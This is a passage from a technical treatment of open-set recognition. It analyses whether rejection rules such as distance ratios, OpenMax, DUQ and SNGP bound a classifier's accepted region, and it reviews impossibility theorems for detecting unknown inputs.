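A nearest-neighbour classifier can also bound its accepted region by comparing two distances. Let $d_1$ be the distance from an input to the nearest training example, and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. The system accepts the input if

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2}\le q$$

for some $q$ below one. An input halfway between a dog and a cat has a ratio of one, so the system rejects it. Far from all the data, the two distances differ by little compared with their size, so the ratio again approaches one.

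The triangle inequality turns this into a bound. If $D$ is the largest distance between training examples of different classes, then $d_2$ is at most $d_1+D$. An accepted input must therefore satisfy $d_1\le q(d_1+D)$, which rearranges to

$$d_1\le\frac{qD}{1-q}.$$

With $q=0.8$, and with $D=8$ as in the four-animal example, the system rejects every input more than 32 units from its nearest training example. The accepted region is smaller than this limit allows. Directly to the right of the dog, it ends 17.5 units from the dog.

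This bound is still loose, and close to the data the ratio behaves much like softmax confidence. The ratio is 0.73 for the first raccoon and 0.48 for the second, so the rule classifies the more distant raccoon as a dog with greater confidence. If all the second raccoon's features were ten times larger, the ratio would rise to 0.96 and the system would reject the input, but the softmax confidence would rise even closer to one.

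A related rule accepts an input if its two nearest training examples have the same label. This rule does not bound the accepted region. If training included two dogs near (4, 0), they would be the two nearest examples for every input far enough to the right.

### Cosine distance

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it does not depend on their lengths. The second raccoon has a cosine distance of 0.008 from the dog, and multiplying all of the raccoon's features by ten leaves that distance unchanged. A threshold on cosine distance alone therefore accepts a cone that extends from the origin to infinity.

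The table compares several rules on the four-animal example. The third input is the second raccoon with its features multiplied by ten. The two kernel machines are trained only on the dog and the frog. The cosine rule accepts inputs within a cosine distance of 0.1.

| Rule for accepting an input as "dog" | (4, 3) | (8, 1) | (80, 10) | Bounded region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial kernel, $b=0$ | accept | accept | accept | no |
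| Radial kernel, $b=-0.25$ | accept | reject | reject | yes |
| Distance to class mean below 3.5 | accept | reject | reject | yes |
| Extreme Value Machine, $\delta=0.1$ | accept | reject | reject | yes |
| Distance ratio at most 0.8 | accept | accept | reject | yes |
| Cosine distance below 0.1 | reject | accept | accept | no |

A system could rescale every feature vector to length one, so that all inputs lie on a sphere. Because the sphere is bounded, any accepted region is bounded too, even if the system accepts every input.

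Whether the Extreme Value Machine's accepted region is bounded depends on the choice of distance. The formula and the experiment on letters use Euclidean distance, which makes the region a union of balls. In their larger experiment on ImageNet photographs, Rudd and colleagues found that Euclidean distance performed poorly and switched to cosine similarity. The score is then constant along every ray from the origin, so the accepted region is no longer a union of balls and is unbounded.

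Adding cosine distance to a fixed multiple of Euclidean distance restores the bound, since the Euclidean part still grows without limit.

### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed OpenMax to replace the softmax in a network that is already trained. It measures distances between whole vectors of logits, which they call activation vectors. The method has two preparatory steps:

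1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these examples to the class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the largest 20 in the main experiment). For class $j$, this gives a cumulative probability $F_j(d)$, which is near 0 at distances typical of the class and near 1 far beyond them.

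For each new input, it then does the following:

3. Rank the logits from highest to lowest and revise the top $\alpha$ of them (ten in the main experiment). If class $j$ has rank $i$ and its mean is at distance $d_j$, multiply its logit by $1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}F_j(d_j)$.
4. Add up the amounts removed from the logits, and use the total as the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

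Suppose a network has three classes, all three are revised, and an input has logits (30, 20, 10). If the input is far from every class mean, each $F_j$ is close to one, so the first logit loses about two thirds, the second loses about one third and the third loses nothing. The revised logits are about 10, 13.3 and 10. "Unknown" gets the amount removed, about 20 + 6.7 = 26.7, so the system rejects the input. If the input is at the mean of the top class but far from the other two, the revised logits are about 30, 13.3 and 10. "Unknown" gets only about 6.7, so the system accepts the input.

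Line 3 of the printed algorithm contains an error. It uses the Weibull survival term, $e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$, but the text specifies the cumulative probability, which is $1-e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$ for a distribution that starts at zero. The survival term is near one close to the mean and near zero far away, so the printed formula would reduce the logits of typical inputs and leave the logits of distant inputs unchanged. The formula would accept the distant input with logits (30, 20, 10), because "unknown" would get a logit of about zero.

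The code that Bendale and Boult released uses the cumulative probability, as the text does, but its rank factors are slightly different. With three revised classes, they are 1, 2/3 and 1/3 instead of the printed 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the top logit of a very distant input falls to zero.

### A gap in the OpenMax proof

Bendale and Boult claim that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of logit vectors. In their proof, they describe OpenMax as a weighted monotonic transformation of the Weibull probabilities and apply the theorem on weighted sums. That theorem requires fixed weights between 0 and 1, but OpenMax uses the logits as weights, and these change with the input, have no upper limit and can be negative.

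Negative logits can make the system accept inputs arbitrarily far from the data. Take the same three classes and an input with logits (30, −90, −100), far from every class mean. With the cumulative probability and the printed rank factors, the calculation is:

| Class | Logit | Share removed | Amount removed | Revised logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 30 | 2/3 | 20 | 10 |
| second | −90 | 1/3 | −30 | −60 |
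| third | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| unknown | | | | −10 |

The first class has the highest logit by 20, so the system accepts the input with a probability only about two billionths below one. Removing a third of −90 raises that logit to −60, and the −30 removed lowers the score for "unknown".

If all three logits are $t$ times larger, the margin becomes $20t$. The system therefore accepts every input farther out along this ray for any useful value of $\epsilon$. The rank factors in the released code don't prevent this. They give revised logits of 0, −30 and −66.7 for the three classes and −63.3 for "unknown", so the first class leads by an even larger margin.

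The theorem therefore also needs the "unknown" logit to exceed all the revised logits for every logit vector far enough from the class means. One way to guarantee this is to require nonnegative logits and revise at least four classes. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two highest logits. Far from every mean, the "unknown" logit is at least $\tfrac34v_1+\tfrac12v_2$, the top class keeps at most $\tfrac14v_1$, and no other class has more than $v_2$. The "unknown" logit therefore exceeds every revised logit by at least $\tfrac14v_1$. Since no logit is negative, $v_1$ must be large whenever the logit vector is far from the origin.

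The four-class requirement comes from the printed rank factors. If the system revises only two classes and the logits are 40, 30 and 0, the revised values far from the data are 20, 30 and 0. "Unknown" gets 20, so the system accepts the input as the second class. With the factors in the released code, the revised values are 0, 15 and 0, and "unknown" gets 55, so the system rejects the input.

Non-negative logits are sufficient for OpenMax to bound the accepted region, but not necessary. The four-animal classifier has negative logits for nearly every input, yet OpenMax still bounds its accepted region if it revises all four classes. Let $a$ be the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, and $b$ the smaller. Far from the data, "unknown" gets $\tfrac34a+\tfrac14b$, while no animal gets more than the larger of $\tfrac14a$ and $\tfrac12b$. The region stays bounded in this case because the negative logits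 are never larger in magnitude than the positive ones.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't solve the problem in general. It leaves the softmax probabilities and the distances between logit vectors unchanged, but it can reverse the OpenMax decision. Adding 100 turns (30, −90, −100) into (130, 10, 0). "Unknown" then scores 90 against 43.3 for the first class, so the system rejects the input. But multiplying the original logits by four before adding 100 gives (220, −260, −300), and the system accepts again. Two networks that give identical softmax probabilities for every input can therefore disagree under OpenMax about which inputs to reject.

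Setting negative logits to zero before computing the distances would meet the condition for the altered vectors but not for the original ones. Both (10, 0, 0) and (10, −1,000,000, −1,000,000) would become (10, 0, 0), so a system that accepted the first would have to accept the second.

A simpler rule needs no condition on the logits. It rejects an input if $F_j(d_j)$ for the class with the highest logit is above a fixed threshold below one. The accepted region then lies inside a finite union of balls around the class means, and the input with logits (30, −90, −100) is outside all of them. Bendale and Boult considered this rule but preferred OpenMax, because they found the threshold hard to choose without knowing which unknown classes would appear.

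## Does a bound in feature space hold for real inputs?

The rules that bound the accepted region do so in feature space, but a deployed system receives photographs or recordings. Whether the bound also limits those inputs depends on the map that turns them into features. If $\varphi$ is this map and $A$ is the set of accepted features, the system accepts the inputs

$$\varphi^{-1}(A)=\{x:\varphi(x)\in A\}.$$

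This set can be unbounded even if $A$ is a small disc.

Suppose a system takes three measurements of each animal but keeps only the first two as features. It accepts an animal as a dog if the features are within 3.5 of the dog at (4, 0). The accepted features form a disc, but the third measurement can take any value, so the accepted measurements form an infinite cylinder. For example, the system accepts both (4, 3, 0) and (4, 3, 1,000,000).

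Any linear map with fewer outputs than inputs has this defect, because it sends some direction to zero, and moving an input in that direction leaves all the features unchanged. A nonlinear map can avoid the problem. For example, the length of a vector is a single number, yet all vectors of length at most 5 fit inside a ball. A bound on the features always bounds the inputs only if the features grow without limit whenever the input does. A ReLU network doesn't guarantee this, because its features stay constant along any part of a ray where all the units of one layer are off.

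### The projection theorem

The matrix in Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier rule can reduce the number of features, so they needed to extend a bound from the mapped space to the original one. Their second theorem is that if a system manages open space risk after a linear map from $n$ dimensions to $m$, it also manages that risk in the original space.

The proof compares volumes. If the accepted open space after the map has volume $V$, the accepted open space before it has a volume of at most

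$$V\,(2r_o)^{n-m},$$

where $r_o$ is the radius of the outer ball in the definition of open space. Each dropped coordinate can only range from $-r_o$ to $r_o$, so it contributes a factor of at most $2r_o$. For the cylinder, which drops one coordinate, the factor is 20 with an outer radius of 10 and 200 with an outer radius of 100. Without an outer ball it is infinite. The theorem therefore limits a volume inside a ball that someone has chosen in advance, and does not show that the accepted inputs are bounded.

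Even with the ball, the limit can be enormous. Dropping 1,000 dimensions with $r_o=10$ gives a factor of about $10^{1301}$. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions, but they consider the bound clean when the risk after the map is zero.

That case is almost empty, because the theorem defines open space after the map as the image of the original open space. Suppose the dog's training example is at (4, 0, 0), with $r=1$ and $r_o=10$. The input (4, 0, 5) is five units away, so it lies in open space, but the map sends both it and the training example to (4, 0). Every other point in the projected disc is also the image of some point in open space. Zero risk therefore means that the system accepts at most a set of zero area.

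One could instead define open space after the map, by removing a disc around each projected training example. A system that accepts only the disc of radius 1 around the dog has no risk in the plane. But the inputs that map to this disc form a cylinder with a volume of about 57 inside the outer ball, and the ball around the dog fills only 4.2 of that, so about 93% of what the system accepts in the original space is open space.

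### A finite number of images

Digital inputs have a limited range, so none of them can be arbitrarily far from the training data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value has 256 settings, there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, or about $10^{7398}$. Any set of these images is finite and fits inside a ball, so the covering proof no longer shows that any class has an infinite region.

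The accepted open space can still include almost every possible image. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 such images. If an image counts as near the data when it differs from a training image by at most 32 levels in each value, each training image has at most $65^{3072}$ such neighbours, so at most about $10^{5574}$ images are near the data. That is at most about one in $10^{1824}$ possible images, and a closed classifier labels all the others too.

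Most of these images look like static and will never come from a camera, so the count doesn't predict how often a deployed system makes mistakes. It does show that limiting pixel values to a finite range doesn't solve the basic problem. Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on noise images whose pixel values had been clipped to the permitted range.

When the range is finite, a bounded accepted region may also fail to reject any input. The features of all $10^{7398}$ images fit inside some ball. If its radius is 20, a rule that accepts everything within 100 of its centre never rejects an image. A useful bound has to exclude features that actual inputs can produce.

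### A change of coordinates

Whether a region is bounded also depends on how the features are represented. Suppose the four-animal classifier replaces each feature by its hyperbolic tangent, $z_i=\tanh(x_i)$, which maps the number line to the interval between −1 and 1. The plane becomes the inside of a square, so every region is bounded. The dog wedge becomes a triangle with area 1.

No decision has to change, because the system can convert the coordinates back before it chooses a label. (This is true in exact arithmetic. In double precision, the hyperbolic tangent of any number above about 19 rounds to 1.)

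The change also alters which inputs are close together. In the original coordinates, the first raccoon, at (4, 3), is closer to the dog than the second, at (8, 1). In the new coordinates, the first is 0.995 from the dog and the second is 0.76 away. A rule that accepts everything within 0.9 of the dog accepts the second raccoon and rejects the first. The region it accepts is part of a disc in the square, but in the original plane that region extends to the right without limit.

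One reply is to require compactness instead of boundedness. In the plane, a region is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge. A continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse never makes a non-compact region compact. The dog triangle is bounded but not compact, because it lacks the side where $x_1$ would be infinite.

This reply deals with the hyperbolic tangent, but someone must still decide which points belong to the space. If the space consists of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, inclusive, it is compact, and so is the accepted region of a system that accepts every image in it. Whether a region is bounded or compact therefore depends on both the classifier and the chosen space, and boundedness also depends on the chosen distance.

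### Vectors of length one

Many networks rescale their feature vectors, or embeddings, to length one. No two points on the resulting sphere are more than 2 apart, so every accepted region is bounded.

The method in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* accepts an input if its features are more than a threshold distance from the prototype of the background examples. On the sphere, this rule accepts everything outside a cap, which is a bounded region, but in an ordinary feature space it would accept everything outside a ball, which is unbounded.

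The share of directions that a system accepts is more informative here. With two features, the directions within a cosine distance of 0.1 from the dog cover 14% of the circle. With 512 features, the same threshold covers about $10^{-186}$ of the sphere. A closed classifier accepts every direction in both cases.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives inputs unlike the training data the same features as known examples. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced the term while developing a network called DUQ. DUQ scores class $c$ by

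$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\,\varphi(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $e_c$ is the class's centroid, $n$ is the number of dimensions of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score fades. With $n=512$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a score above 0.5 requires the transformed features to lie within 2.7 of the centroid. Training pulls known examples towards their own centroid and away from the others, but it doesn't determine where any other input should go.

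Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from some noise. A network can ignore $x_2$ and still achieve the best possible accuracy. Such a network gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), so no rejection rule that uses only the features can accept one and reject the other.

Whether the network should ignore $x_2$ depends on what $x_2$ measures. A medical measurement 1,000 standard deviations from normal should raise an alarm, but the network is right to ignore the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels do not indicate which case applies.

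van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, plotted the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network on two round clusters, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the plane almost onto a line, and a point from an empty area landed on top of one of the classes.

Their model combined a network with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from its training data. They showed that the training objective encourages collapse. Once the model fits the data, the remaining term in the objective is a penalty that decreases as the determinant of a matrix of kernel values between training examples decreases. For two examples with kernel value $k$ and no noise term, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which approaches zero as their features come together.

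Collapse differs from a real resemblance between classes, such as a wolf that looks like a dog. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls confident mistakes caused by such resemblance the "familiarity trap".

### Networks that preserve distance

A network cannot collapse distant inputs onto the same features if it satisfies

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

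for every pair of inputs, with $L_1$ above zero. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz. The left-hand inequality is what carries a bound back to the inputs. If a system accepts only features within $R$ of some training example's features, it accepts only inputs within $R/L_1$ of that example. The right-hand inequality prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

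DUQ encourages both properties by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^2.$$

The gradient penalty applies when the total score changes too quickly or too slowly with the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why it works speculative, because the penalty has no effect on sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,071 independent directions at right angles to a single gradient.

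Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, relied on the structure of residual networks. Each block in such a network adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes at most $\alpha$ times as fast as the input, then

$$\lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert\ge\lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\ge(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

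Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), uses spectral normalization to limit $\alpha$. At each training step, it estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector, then scales the matrix down if this exceeds a set limit. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process.

The guarantee weakens with every block. Twelve blocks with $\alpha=0.9$ give $L_1=10^{-12}$, so accepting features within 2 units of a training example guarantees only that the inputs are within two trillion units of it. Two 32 by 32 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1 are at most 55.4 units apart, so the guarantee excludes none of them. It could exclude some only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.24.

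The argument also requires each block to have as many outputs as inputs, whereas image networks usually reduce thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that no continuous map from more dimensions to fewer can be one-to-one on a region with an interior, so such a network cannot satisfy the left-hand inequality over the whole range of pixel values. Liu and colleagues state their condition for a data manifold, a surface that can have far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. The condition can hold there, but that guarantees nothing about inputs off the surface, such as static.

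They also report that convolutional layers needed a looser limit than the proof assumes to perform well, and they ask whether some other mechanism explains the results. Even a good guarantee would be about pixel distance, which is a poor guide to content. A photograph of a dog shifted sideways by a few pixels could be farther from the original than a photograph of a raccoon on the same lawn.

SNGP's last layer has a separate weakness. The variance of an exact Gaussian process with a radial kernel rises to a fixed level far from the data, so rejecting inputs whose variance is above a threshold set below that level bounds the accepted region in feature space. SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 random cosine waves to save computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the uncertainty then shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, even in areas without data. In their one-dimensional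 example, the model was very uncertain in an area without data after training on 1,000 points, but not after training on a million.

The cosines also make the accepted region unbounded. Along any ray, a finite set of cosine waves returns arbitrarily close to any earlier combination of values infinitely often, so a model that accepts a training example by some margin also accepts points arbitrarily far from it. With 1,024 waves, these points are too far apart to matter in practice.

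### Results with and without the constraint

The table compares models that all have a distance-based output layer, with and without a constraint on the layers before it. SV-DKL and GPDNN are two earlier combinations of a network with a Gaussian process. The image models were trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the unknown inputs were house numbers (SVHN) or photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100). The language model learned to recognize 150 types of request to a chatbot, and the unknown inputs were requests of other types. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Like the AUROC, it is 1 for a perfect ranking.

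| Model | Unknown inputs | Measure | No constraint | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | house numbers | AUROC | 0.861 | 0.927 |
| SV-DKL | house numbers | AUROC | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | house numbers | AUROC | 0.876 | 0.958 |
| SNGP | house numbers | AUPR | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| SNGP | other photographs | AUPR | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| SNGP | other requests | AUROC | 0.941 | 0.969 |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL ranked unknown inputs no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the known images correctly. SV-DKL's two results come from different types of network, as do GPDNN's, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference. The SNGP rows better isolate the effect of spectral normalization, with gains between 0.014 and 0.028.

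DUQ without the penalty also did worse than an ordinary softmax network, which scored 0.906 on the same test, so a score that falls with distance in feature space did not help there by itself. The penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy on known images from 94.2% to 93.2%. When the training images were clothing and the unknowns were digits, a weak penalty raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.948 to 0.955, but the strongest penalty lowered it to 0.934.

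The gradient penalty in DUQ has caused trouble in later work. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It attributes this to the penalty. When spectral normalization replaced the penalty, DUQ could be trained with careful tuning, but other methods were more stable and gave better results. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also removes the penalty and replaces the feature extractor with a network whose design fixes both constants in the inequality.

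Another successor, DDU, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats low density as a sign of an unknown input. It uses spectral normalization and residual connections, which *probly* (2026) describes as making the map from inputs to features "approximately bi-Lipschitz". An approximate property may well improve detection, but it is not enough to prove that a bound in feature space also holds for the inputs.

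### Missing familiar features

Even without collapse, a network's features may not represent what is new about an unknown object. A network trained on dogs, cats, frogs and birds might learn to detect whiskers, floppy ears, feathers and webbed feet. A raccoon has whiskers, but its black mask and ringed tail may not activate any detector. They would then have no effect on the features, like the third measurement in the cylinder example.

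Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the largest-logit score usually detects unknown classes mainly because familiar features are absent, and that it hardly responds to new features. An unknown object activates fewer of the learned detectors that support any known class, so its largest logit tends to be lower.

In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 detectors had activations above 1 for images of known classes, compared with about 6 for images of the other four classes. Earlier studies had found that unknown classes also produce shorter feature vectors. A system that rescales every vector to length one discards this difference in length.

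Different backgrounds alone could explain the fewer activations, so a second experiment used photographs in which the outline of each object was available. It trained a network on eight classes and blurred only the object in each photograph. A detector whose activity fell had been responding to the presence of something in the object, while one whose activity rose had been responding to an absence.

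They then examined 857 images of unknown classes. For the image with the lowest score, they measured how much each group of detectors lowered the largest logit relative to its average for known images. Detectors of presence that normally raise the logit accounted for 6.23 of the drop, detectors of absence that normally lower it for 1.11, and the remaining detectors for 0.18. Across all 857 images, the first group produced nearly all the variation in the score.

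Detectors that count against the predicted class contributed almost nothing to the drop. If the unknown objects had strongly activated these detectors, the detectors would have produced much of the drop, and the result would have counted against the hypothesis. But the experiment tested only the largest-logit score, and a different score might make more use of new features.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

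- **The largest logit should detect unknown classes better than Mahalanobis distance.** This distance runs from the features to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the overall spread of the features, and it takes account of features that are irrelevant to the class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.883 for the largest logit and 0.597 for Mahalanobis distance.
- **Hiding part of a known object should make it look unknown.** Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
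- **Training on additional classes should help.** Adding 80 classes to a network with ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The first prediction gives the hypothesis only limited support, because Mahalanobis distance performs much better elsewhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.942 for a version of it with additional tuning in the test with clothing images and digits. The third prediction would also follow if networks detected new features, since extra classes could supply detectors for them. The occlusion result fits the hypothesis more directly, although blurring is an extreme form of occlusion.

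Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, also observe that unknown inputs tend to land within the region of known features, not at random across the whole space. Their method gives each class a reciprocal point representing everything outside that class, and trains the class's examples to stay at a learned distance from it. This moves the known classes to the edge of the feature space and leaves the middle for unknown ones. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting feature space as bounded, but the loss applies only to training examples, so it does not prevent other inputs from landing outside the bound.

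If unknown inputs gather in the middle, an outer limit on the accepted region will not reject them. In the four-animal example, an input that activates no detectors would land at the origin, which is 4 units from each class. Discs of radius 3.5 around the classes exclude the origin, but discs of radius 4.5 include it. Both rules are bounded, so the difference comes from how tightly the accepted region fits the known classes.

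A familiar object can also keep a classifier from detecting an unknown one. In a photograph of a dog beside a raccoon, the dog activates all the usual detectors, and the largest logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. One can also construct inputs that match the features of a known class without belonging to it.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds a second score to address these limits. In one example, rockets are the only known class, and aeroplanes have such similar features that a familiarity score fails to flag them as unknown. The second score is meant to detect parts of the input that the learned features leave unexplained, so the method uses information that a rule confined to feature space would lose.

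## Can any bounded rule reject all unknown inputs?

Only a rule that rejects every input is guaranteed to reject all unknown ones, because an unknown class could lie entirely inside any region that a rule accepts. Suppose the four-animal classifier labels everything within 3.5 of the dog photograph at (4, 0) as a dog. If wolves have features close to (4.5, 0.5), it labels every wolf as a dog. Shrinking the radius to 0.5 excludes the wolves, but the classifier would still accept coyotes if their features were close to (4.1, 0). Bounding the accepted region prevents errors far from the training data but not errors close to it.

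OpenMax can mistake an unknown input for a known class. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a subway train, an unknown class in their test, which OpenMax labelled "streetcar" with a probability of 0.64. Softmax gave the same label a probability of only 0.52. OpenMax lowers the logits of high-ranking classes whose means are far from the input, which can widen the lead of a class whose mean is close to an unknown input. This probably happened with the subway train.

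Bendale and Boult expect their system, OpenMax, to accept unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. An unfamiliar species of shark, for example, may produce logits too similar to those of a known shark for the system to reject it. OpenMax was much better at rejecting "fooling" images, artificial pictures that other researchers had optimized to score highly for one class. The optimization raises that score without adjusting the scores of related classes, so the logit vector is far from the class mean.

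### Small changes in radius, large changes in volume

In 100 dimensions, enlarging a ball's radius by 10% multiplies its volume by $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Suppose dogs have 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a dog from the centre is the sum of 100 squared deviations that average 1, so nearly all dogs lie about 10 units out. A ball that accepts half of them has a radius of 9.97, and one that accepts 95% has a radius of 11.15. The second ball is 12% wider, but its volume is about 75,000 times as large.

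How much this extra volume matters depends on where unknown inputs land. If they were spread evenly over a ball twice as wide as the larger one, the chance of landing in the accepted region would be $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. But real unknown inputs aren't spread evenly. Wolves, like dogs, have fur and four legs, and people photograph them in similar light, so their features will cluster near those of dogs.

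If wolves have the same bell curve as dogs, but centred 3 units away, the ball that accepts 95% of dogs also accepts about 84% of wolves. With two features instead of 100, a disc that accepts 95% of dogs would accept about 23% of wolves. The squared distance from the dogs' centre averages 109 for wolves and 100 for dogs, but it typically varies by about 15 within each species, which hides the difference. A developer who had photographs of wolves could place a plane halfway between the two centres and misclassify fewer than 7% of each species. The features do separate the species, but the dog photographs don't show in which direction wolves differ.

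### The cost in coverage

A smaller ball rejects more wolves and also more dogs. In this example, a ball small enough to reject 95% of the wolves accepts only about 14% of the dogs.

The same problem arises with balls drawn around individual training examples. Two random dogs in the example are typically 14 units apart, farther from each other than from the centre of their class. With 1,000 training photographs, the one nearest to a new dog is typically about 11.5 units away, and with a million, still about 10. If the system accepted only inputs within 5 units of a training example, practically every new dog would fall in open space. Real features are correlated, so a real class behaves as if it had fewer dimensions, which weakens the effect.

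The trade-off also appeared in OpenMax. When Bendale and Boult fitted the Weibull distribution to more of the largest distances in each class, the system rejected more unknown images but also more known ones. The overall F-measure fell when the fit used more than 20 distances. OpenMax rejected one photograph of a mushroom that softmax had labeled correctly with a probability of 0.9991.

### Overlapping classes

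Where a known class and an unknown class produce identical inputs, no rule can separate them. Suppose there is a single feature, on which dogs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and wolves between 0.8 and 1.8. A fifth of each species falls between 0.8 and 1. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are wolves, accepting that interval causes an error rate of $0.2\alpha$, and rejecting it causes one of $0.2(1-\alpha)$. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

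$$0.2\,\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha).$$

The best rule accepts the interval when wolves are rare and rejects it when they are common, but photographs of dogs give no information about how common wolves will be.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), turned this difficulty into an impossibility theorem. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows. It has to do so at a single rate for every permitted pair of known and unknown distributions. In most of their results it also has to do so for every $\alpha$. The error rate of any fixed rule is

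$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{error on known inputs}+\alpha\times\text{error on unknown inputs},$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$. In the example, the lowest achievable error rises from zero to 0.1 at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and then falls back towards zero. No straight line can follow that peak, so an algorithm that doesn't know $\alpha$ must do badly for some values of it.

The theorem covers any case of overlap in which one available rule makes no errors on known inputs, as accepting everything does, and another makes none on unknown inputs, as rejecting everything does. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that overlapping classes can be learnable if $\alpha$ is known in advance. Even then, the algorithm only approaches the lowest achievable error, which is one input in ten in the example with equal numbers of dogs and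 wolves.

The problem remains even when no threshold has to be chosen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which requires only a ranking. For example, suppose that half of all dogs have feature value A and half have B, and that an unknown class always has A. The best ranking ranks A as more likely to be unknown than B, and its AUROC is 0.75. If the unknown class always has B instead, the same ranking scores 0.25. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which ranking to use.

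### Classes that never overlap

Even if no feature vector belongs to both known and unknown classes, a classifier may be unable to reject every unknown input without also rejecting many known ones. Suppose there are 300 possible feature vectors, of which a random 200 belong to known classes and the other 100 to unknown ones. A training set of 100 examples contains at most 100 of the known vectors, so at least 100 remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the 100 unknown vectors. A rule that accepts all unseen vectors will accept every unknown input, while one that rejects them all will also reject at least half of the known inputs, if the known vectors are equally common.

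Garov and Chaudhuri use this construction, with ever larger sets of points, to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If known and unknown classes can divide arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, no fixed number of training examples is enough in every case.

A weaker goal, called non-uniform learnability, lets the algorithm draw as many examples as it needs, and that number may depend on the classes. This goal is also impossible to meet in general if the only assumption is that the classes don't overlap. Any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many pairs of known and unknown classes, and an algorithm that guards against all of them has to reject too many known inputs. For every algorithm and any margin, however small, some pair of classes keeps the expected error above $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ minus that margin, which is about 25% when half the inputs are unknown.

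This result also disproved Fang and colleagues' 2022 conjecture that detection might be learnable whenever some available rule makes no errors and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses a very simple set of rules, each of which rejects a single number from 0 to 1 and accepts all the others in that range.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for rules based on fully connected neural networks, non-overlapping classes are learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network then suffices. Digital images meet this condition, but it helps very little. In a finite space, a rule can succeed by accepting exactly the inputs that appeared in training. If a class consists of $N$ equally likely images, such a rule needs about $3N$ training images to accept 95% of them, and $N$ could be astronomically large.

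### Assumptions that make detection possible

Positive results need an assumption about where the classes can lie, in addition to the assumption that they do not overlap. The table lists several such assumptions that Garov and Chaudhuri studied.

| Further assumption | Rule that works | Can one fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | no |
| unknown inputs are more than $\tau$ from all known ones | accept within $\tau$ of a training example | only if the known classes have a limited extent |
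| the density of the known or unknown inputs changes gradually | accept small balls, or areas of high estimated density | only if the known classes have a limited extent |
| known inputs fill a convex shape | none, with two or more features | no |
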